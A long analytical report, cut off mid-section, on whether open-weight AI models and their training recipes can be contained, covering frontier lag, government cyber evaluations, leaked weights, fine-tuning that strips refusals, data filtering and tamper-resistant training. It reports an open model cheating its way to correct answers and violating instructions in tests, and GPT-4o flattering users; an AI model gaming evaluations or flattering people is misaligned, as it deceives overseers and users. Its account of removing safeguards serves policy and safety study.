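# Containing open-weight models and their training recipes once open systems reach the frontier

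## What is published when an AI model is open, and what would it mean to contain it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text or code by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access over the internet. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish theirs for anyone to download. A model with downloadable weights is called an open-weight model, and its developer often also publishes a technical report on how it was trained.

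In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those of the attackers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, instead stresses that nobody can recall weights after their release and that users can train away the built-in safeguards at little cost. Both positions start from the fact that the developer has no control over a downloaded copy. What anyone can still hold back depends on exactly what the developer publishes, which in turn depends on how the model was made.

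### How developers make a large language model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has documented the whole process for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how work on the 32-billion-parameter version began with pre-training. In this phase, the developer collects a very large body of text and code and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable, and the cycle repeats, in this case over about 5.5 trillion tokens. A shorter phase, mid-training, continues the same exercise on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The model is then trained to handle long inputs on a further 100 billion tokens, a mix that includes long scientific documents.

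These phases produce a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. They also leave behind the collected data, the software that cleaned it, the training code, the logs of each run and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. Ai2 followed this with preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes last, the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes how this works for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The team, based at a university in Abu Dhabi, placed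 its largest model in environments such as a search engine or a simulated user. It trained five specialist versions, for instance in search and in scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into a single model within minutes. Post-training produces example answers, task environments, scoring programs and the final weights. Developers also do most of the training to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

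Pre-training costs far more than post-training. Olmo 3 took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, with about 47 days for pre-training and its extensions and nine for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per processor-hour. They add that the 56 days were spent applying a finished recipe and included hardly any time for research that might have changed it.

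Post-training can still change a model's abilities considerably. Z.ai states in its model card for *GLM-5.3*, released in August 2026, that the model has the same base as the earlier GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which measures attempts to exploit hardened software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and the company acknowledges that cyber capability developed faster than it expected. This matters for containment because GLM-5.2 was already public, so the base, the most expensive ingredient of GLM-5.3, could be downloaded before GLM-5.3 existed. Turning that base into the stronger model took knowledge of post-training, a stock of task environments and the computation to use them.

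A training recipe is the knowledge needed to produce a model: its architecture, how its data is prepared, the order of the training stages, and the algorithms and their settings. Developers make many of these choices before the expensive training run begins. For example, the K2 Team fitted a rule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) across models of several sizes, and chose its mix of data by predicting how the full-scale model would score.

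### Degrees of openness

Software developers use "open source" for a program whose code anyone may inspect, change and redistribute. The term has become unreliable for AI because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, many supposedly open releases exclude the training data or the full code. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* summarises an attempt by researchers and companies to replace the choice between open and closed with a gradient, on which a developer may open one component, such as the weights, and keep another closed. Three positions on that gradient describe most current models.

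Services such as Anthropic's Claude are at the closed end. Users send requests and receive answers, while the weights stay on servers that the company or its partners control. Anthropic can therefore observe how people use the model. CBS News describes a case in which the company found uses that could help develop biological weapons, banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. If the users had run the model on their own hardware, the developer would probably have seen none of this activity.

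Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fall between the most and least open releases. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a service in July 2026 and published the weights later that month. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), it also released a technical report and parts of the infrastructure code, including tools for running agents at scale. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published its method of collecting the datasets but not the datasets themselves, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the model from scratch. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's report on an earlier model, indicates how much detail such reports contain. It gives the quantity of pre-training data (15.5 trillion tokens), introduces a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and outlines the post-training stages. Z.ai's model card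 for GLM-5.3 refers readers to the report on GLM-5, an older model.

Ai2's Olmo 3 is an example of full release. The institute's announcement, *Olmo 3*, defines "fully open" as making the training data, code and weights public, including those from every intermediate stage. A researcher can take a checkpoint from the middle of training, change the data and continue from there.

| Model | Weights | Account of the method | Training data |
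|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Closed | Largely undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Kimi K3 | Published | Technical report, parts of the infrastructure code | Not released |
| GLM-5.3 | Published | Report on the earlier GLM-5 | Undisclosed for the 5.3 stage |
| Olmo 3 | Published, with checkpoints | Report, training and evaluation code, logs | Published |

Full releases have so far come mostly from research institutes, with models much smaller than the largest ones. The *K2-Horizon* models narrow that gap, with the largest at 375 billion parameters. Across six models, the team published 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. The team reports that the largest model competes with strong open-weight models on coding and agentic tasks and falls short mainly in expert-level science. Complete recipes at this scale are recent, and they weaken the assumption that developers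 of capable open models will always keep their data and pipelines private.

### Four objects of control

A government or company that wants to limit the spread of a capability can target the weights, the training recipe, the outputs of a stronger model or the computing hardware. Because these are different kinds of goods, a control that works for one may be useless for another.

**The weights** are a file that can be copied perfectly. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3 as 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. Before release, a developer can keep the file secret. After release, its main means of control is the licence. Moonshot AI allows anyone to copy, modify and redistribute Kimi K3, but a company that sells access to language models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months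 needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. Such a clause can bind an established firm with assets and a reputation, but it does little against a user who does not care about the terms. Özcan and colleagues recall allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence.

**The recipe** is knowledge. Some of it is recorded in code, datasets and published papers, but engineers also take it with them when they change employers. Readers who have understood a method still know it if the paper disappears. Knowledge is harder to use than a file, though, because the reader needs data, hardware and the skill to fill in what the paper leaves out.

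**The outputs of a stronger model** can be used to train another model, a technique known as distillation. The outputs are easy to copy, but when the stronger model is closed, developers must get them through its owner's service. The owner can cap usage, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. According to The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals*, senior US officials said they had evidence that Moonshot had covertly trained on American models in this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. These controls are useful only until an open-weight model is equally good, because developers can then generate the same material on private hardware.

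**Compute**, the processors and data centres that perform the training, is a physical good. Nobody can copy a chip as they would a file, factories produce a limited number, and customs officers can stop a shipment. Hardware is therefore the most familiar target for a state, although foreign customers can rent processors remotely without importing them. US export controls on AI chips were in force when DeepSeek built R1, an open-weight model that came close to the frontier, the highest capability any model had shown at the time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites technical commentary that attributes the model's low cost partly to engineering under that constraint. The controls evidently did not prevent the model, but we cannot tell from the release alone whether they delayed it.

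The four also interact, because publishing the weights undoes much of what secrecy about the recipe might have protected, at least where people want to use the capability rather than build its successor. Training a comparable model takes a recipe, data and a great deal of compute, whereas someone who downloads finished weights needs only enough hardware to run them. That can still be a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on a system with 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors on which such models run.

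### Containment, friction and delay

Containment means keeping weights or a recipe from reaching people outside a chosen group. This is hard to do with a file, because a single copy that gets out can supply everyone else. Friction is any added cost, time, skill or exposure that makes a capability harder, but not impossible, to obtain or use. Delay is friction in which people outside the group get the capability later than they otherwise would have. The hardware that Kimi K3 needs is friction with no fixed end date, and it is a far greater obstacle for an individual than for a state or a large company.

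GLM-5.3 shows how one measure can fail by the first standard and succeed by the second. DeepLearning.AI reports in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that Z.ai launched the model as a paid service but, citing its cyber capability, held the weights back for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. This achieved no lasting containment, because the weights then went up on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The model's page there later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, which may include many repeat downloads by the same user. It also listed 37 quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Friction can therefore decrease after a release, as other people make the model easier to run.

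The two-week hold did create some friction. Anyone could still buy access to the model, with subscriptions from $18 a month, but Z.ai withheld the means to run it unobserved and strip out its refusals. An attacker had to either use a service that the company could monitor or wait. The hold also gave the partners time to test the model first, though the value of that time depends on what they and other defenders did with it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, and can keep that condition for as long as the weights stay closed.

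Closed developers can still contain the highest capabilities in this way because open-weight models have not matched them across the board. Moonshot acknowledged at launch that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap also depends on the measure. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored above every closed model in the comparison at finding software vulnerabilities, but on ExploitBench it scored 54.4, far below the best closed model's 78.0. If open-weight models reach the frontier, locking up a closed model's weights will no longer keep that level of capability from anyone with the hardware to run an open one. The question is which of the four objects anyone could still control at that point, how much delay that control would achieve, and how much it would burden people who use open models for legitimate work.

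## How close are open-weight models to the frontier?

Researchers usually express the distance between open-weight and closed models as a lag, which is the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the earliest closed model that scores at least as high on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests into one score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag of a few months can therefore accompany a large difference in ability, because closed developers keep improving their models while open-weight developers catch up with the old ones.

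The lag also grows for as long as nobody releases a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the day the weights become public and uses a related index whose scale stays the same over the years. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Among earlier flagship models, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from a US company, arrived on 1 December 2026 with a lag of 175 days. The lag did not shrink steadily across these examples, and the best open release of late 2026 was about as far behind as Llama had been two years before.

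### General capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It averaged over many days so that the result would not depend on a single release. The average gap was eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

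The estimated lag depends on what counts as "significantly better", since index scores have wide margins of error. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of roughly 148 to 159. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculating the index each time, and treated the open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. This rule is generous to open models and gives a lag of four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

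Epoch AI gives two further reasons why its figure may be too low. Closed developers do not always release their strongest models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and if those companies run the models badly, some of the extra gap on private benchmarks is due to the hosting.

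The estimated lag can shift by months depending on the benchmark, even for a single model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. That makes the lag six months instead of 3.4. In an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Kimi K3 was level with Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index but only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical work with software tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

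### The UK study of cyber skills

The case for containment rests mostly on a few dangerous skills, so an average over many subjects is of limited use for deciding what to contain. The most detailed evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models' cyber skills since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI picked as candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they were released.

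The first part of the study had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering, attacks on websites and cryptography. AISI sorted them by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suited a technically trained person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

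The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack without help. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has initial access must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, almost seven months its senior. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier itself.

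AISI concludes from these results that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which must have lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because they come from few simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete run would not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

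The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models being compared solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. An attacker who pays a fortieth of the price can afford many more attempts, which makes up for some unreliability but doesn't help with a step the model can never complete.

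### Exploit development and biology

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The results were much less favourable to open models. The main test was ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's collection of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. A model is given a known vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The two institutes also repeated the 32-step network attack. The table gives their results, with the more exact ExploitBench averages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

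| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Simulated network, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the network attack in one run out of ten. In earlier tests, only four closed models had finished it, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

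These results are consistent with the lag of four to seven months, because the institutes compared Kimi K3 with the newest closed models and did not look for an older one with the same score. After a sudden advance in closed models, an open model can be far less capable and still only a few months behind. The institutes had also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the institutes did in testing. The assessment was also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the choice of tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. Even so, a model that Raschka places 95 days behind in general ability produced no complete exploits, while the leading closed models produced 20. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason, since Anthropic blocks advanced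 hacking requests and an imitator would therefore learn little about hacking from Claude's answers.

There is less evidence for biology. The safety non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a report by TechCrunch, SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The cyber result is consistent with the findings of CAISI, which rated GLM-5.2 below GPT-5.5 but level with Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from cyber tests, so this agreement should not be taken as support for the biology result. Success on computer-based tasks also would not show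 how much a model helps someone who has to do the laboratory work.

### Long tasks, larger budgets and the advance of April 2026

The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to depend more on the length of the task than on its technical difficulty. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models in technical depth on self-contained tasks. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require a long chain of steps that build on one another. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better. Since GPT-5.2 was six months older than GLM-5.2, the lag on this kind of work was more than six months.

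Test scores also depend on how hard testers try to get the best out of a model. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models and believes that it slightly underestimated them. A larger token budget alone can raise performance substantially. According to a summary of *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers repeated its failed attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. They estimated that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Larger budgets help both open and closed models, so they do not necessarily narrow the lag, but a determined user can get more out of an open model than a standard test indicates.

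In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the biggest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. The open-weight models in the July study matched closed models from before that advance, and AISI stressed that it could not predict from the results whether later open-weight models would repeat it. Whether they do affects how long defenders have to prepare before comparable abilities are available without safeguards.

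GLM-5.3, whose weights followed in August, was the first strong candidate. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had first announced for Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite an assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

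The two models have the same kind of ability, but not necessarily to the same degree. Barry's October 2026 analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Even counting back from October, and not from the model's release, gives March or April, so on that index GLM-5.3 had at best reached the beginning of the advance. Some of its successes also need a closer look, because a correct answer reached by cheating is weak evidence of the skill being tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions.

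A later result suggests a smaller gap. The testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. In two simulated company networks, DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks on average and Daybreak 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model, GPT-6-Sol. Because this is a second-hand account of only two scenarios, in which the models followed multistage instructions, it is weak evidence that open models have caught up at planning long attacks. But it is a reason not to assume that their earlier failures on such tasks are permanent.

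### Skills for which the premise holds

No open-weight model had reached the frontier by December 2026, if that means matching the best closed model. On the index that Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Open models come closest to the frontier in everyday programming and work with software tools. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. For such work, a customer can now replace a closed model with an open one that is a few months behind.

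In cybersecurity, how close open-weight models come to the frontier depends on how much of the attacker's work is already done, as two tests of GLM-5.3 from autumn 2026 illustrate. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The fixes revealed where the flaws were, so the model did not have to find them. It produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. In *php2shell*, the security firm Hacktron gave five models a working exploit to adapt to a realistic, separately configured server. Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within hours. GLM-5.3 made partial progress but failed after more than 20 hours, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not get past the first stage. One task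 from one firm cannot establish a general ranking, but the result agrees with the larger studies, in which open models did worst on long attacks.

For containment, the Firefox result matters more than the ranking, because an open-weight model that is good enough for a given attack is dangerous even if it trails the best closed model. Restricting access to closed models can still keep the most demanding attacks out of reach of people who depend on open ones, at least for some months, but it no longer prevents the kind of attack GLM-5.3 carried out for $1,000.

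## Can released weights be recalled or made safe to release?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and that users later downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could take down its own page, but it cannot delete or replace the copies. Developers therefore cannot undo an open release, though they can release a closed model's weights at any time.

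### How copies spread

Meta lost control of a model it had not meant to publish. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices under US copyright law to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face. In one case GitHub removed a script that fetched the files but contained no weights, and the files stayed available elsewhere. Within weeks programmers were running the smallest LLaMA model on laptops. In July 2023 Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

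Meta could at least object that the leak broke its licence. A developer that publishes weights on purpose usually can't make that objection, because licences like Kimi K3's allow users to repost the weights on other sites.

Removing the main copy can still help. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads slows a model's spread, and a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. The developer would have to act fast, because people can copy even a file as large as Kimi K3's within hours. But few hobbyists will store and share a file that large, whereas the smaller LLaMA models fitted easily on a home computer. Withdrawing a very large model within hours might therefore keep it from many individuals, though probably not from a company or state that wanted a copy.

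A recall would also have to cover modified versions of the model, because users fine-tune, compress and merge open models, then upload the results under new names. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to trace these versions. Developers can embed a watermark in the weights, and researchers can statistically compare the weights of two models to see whether one came from the other. The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting, which helps investigators but which a careful person can avoid. They help find copies on public sites, which hosts can then remove, but they do not reveal what someone runs in private.

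### The safeguards that end at release

Closed developers can check who their customers are, screen requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. These measures all depend on control of access, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Control of access also lets the provider of a closed model correct a flaw for all its users at once, while a corrected open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. A developer can publish a content filter with the weights, and a company building a legitimate product may well keep it, but anyone else can switch it off.

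Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded model still has them, but they are weak because post-training only teaches a model to withhold some of what it has already learned. Further training can undo this and leave the knowledge intact. Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets sometimes erodes refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what happens when refusals are removed deliberately. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then complied with nearly every unsafe request, while its scores on general tests held up.

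Only one capable person or team has to remove a model's safeguards, because everyone else can download the result. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards were deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. For the largest language models, hardware is still an obstacle, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

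### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case

If users can remove a model's refusals, its developer needs to know what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards and trained it for harm. The developer learns little about this from testing the model as it will be published. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure it for gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

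They made one version for biology and another for cyberattacks. They trained the biology version on expert material about laboratory work and taught it to use a web browser. They trained the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a prepared program and retrieving a hidden piece of text. They mainly compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

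The biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down, but below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cyber training hardly helped. Every model in the comparison, including o3, scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They concluded that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could already do, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

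METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses. Their training data were limited, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the material that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

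A larger problem is relying on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models make possible. If every developer compares its model only with those already public, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and argue that developers must consider absolute risk too. The cyber result also soon became outdated, because after Kimi K3's success on a simulated network in July 2026, developers could no longer assume that open models fail at such tasks. Yet few developers seem to repeat the test. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a reported test of this kind before release.

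### Filtering the training data

When a model without safeguards is too dangerous to publish, the developer has to change what the weights contain. The most direct approach is never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then searched the pre-training data for those terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed without further review. A small model trained to classify documents could then identify which of the rest to discard. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

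The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two suspicious terms. The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. The questions are fairly harmless and stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Because a model could get 46% of them right by always choosing the longest answer, the team also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of general knowledge.

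The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and were the most resistant in all but one comparison. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the added safeguards but did not restore the biology knowledge that filtering had removed.

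It is less certain whether this would stop a real attacker. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $70 at two dollars per processor-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues assumed for the H100. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable training data would be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of this material an attacker would need. Their models were also small and had no instruction training, and a multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory.

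OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had removed some hazardous material from the pre-training data and roughly halved the data it took from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without that halving, and found no clear difference in biology. Both studies can be right, because a model can still learn a great deal from half of a dataset, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the result depends on how a developer filters the data, but developers rarely publish enough detail to check. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

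### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that has already pre-trained a model would prefer a safeguard it can add afterwards, and several methods try to make dangerous knowledge unusable in a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble the internal activity that hazardous text triggers, while preserving its response to ordinary text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out harmful behaviour, then trains the model not to show it. TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. If such methods worked fully, removing the safeguards would cost almost as much as training a new model.

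In outside tests, these defences have fallen well short of that. Their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues say that even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked the models. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because two earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Tse and colleagues cite tests in which ten training examples, none of them about the hazardous subject, were enough to break leading methods for making a model forget. These methods probably hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little further training makes it accessible again. Casper and colleagues think the methods might work better with longer training or if applied during pre-training, but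 they also say that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove once a model has learned them.

Researchers have mostly tested the defences against fine-tuning, but other changes can also weaken a model's safeguards, including quantization, which compresses the model. A defence could therefore pass its tests and still fail in a compressed version that appears after release.

### Removable modules

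Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic calls it a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted a full version for vetted laboratories and a restricted one for the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both from a single training run. The method, developed by AE Studio and Anthropic, is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

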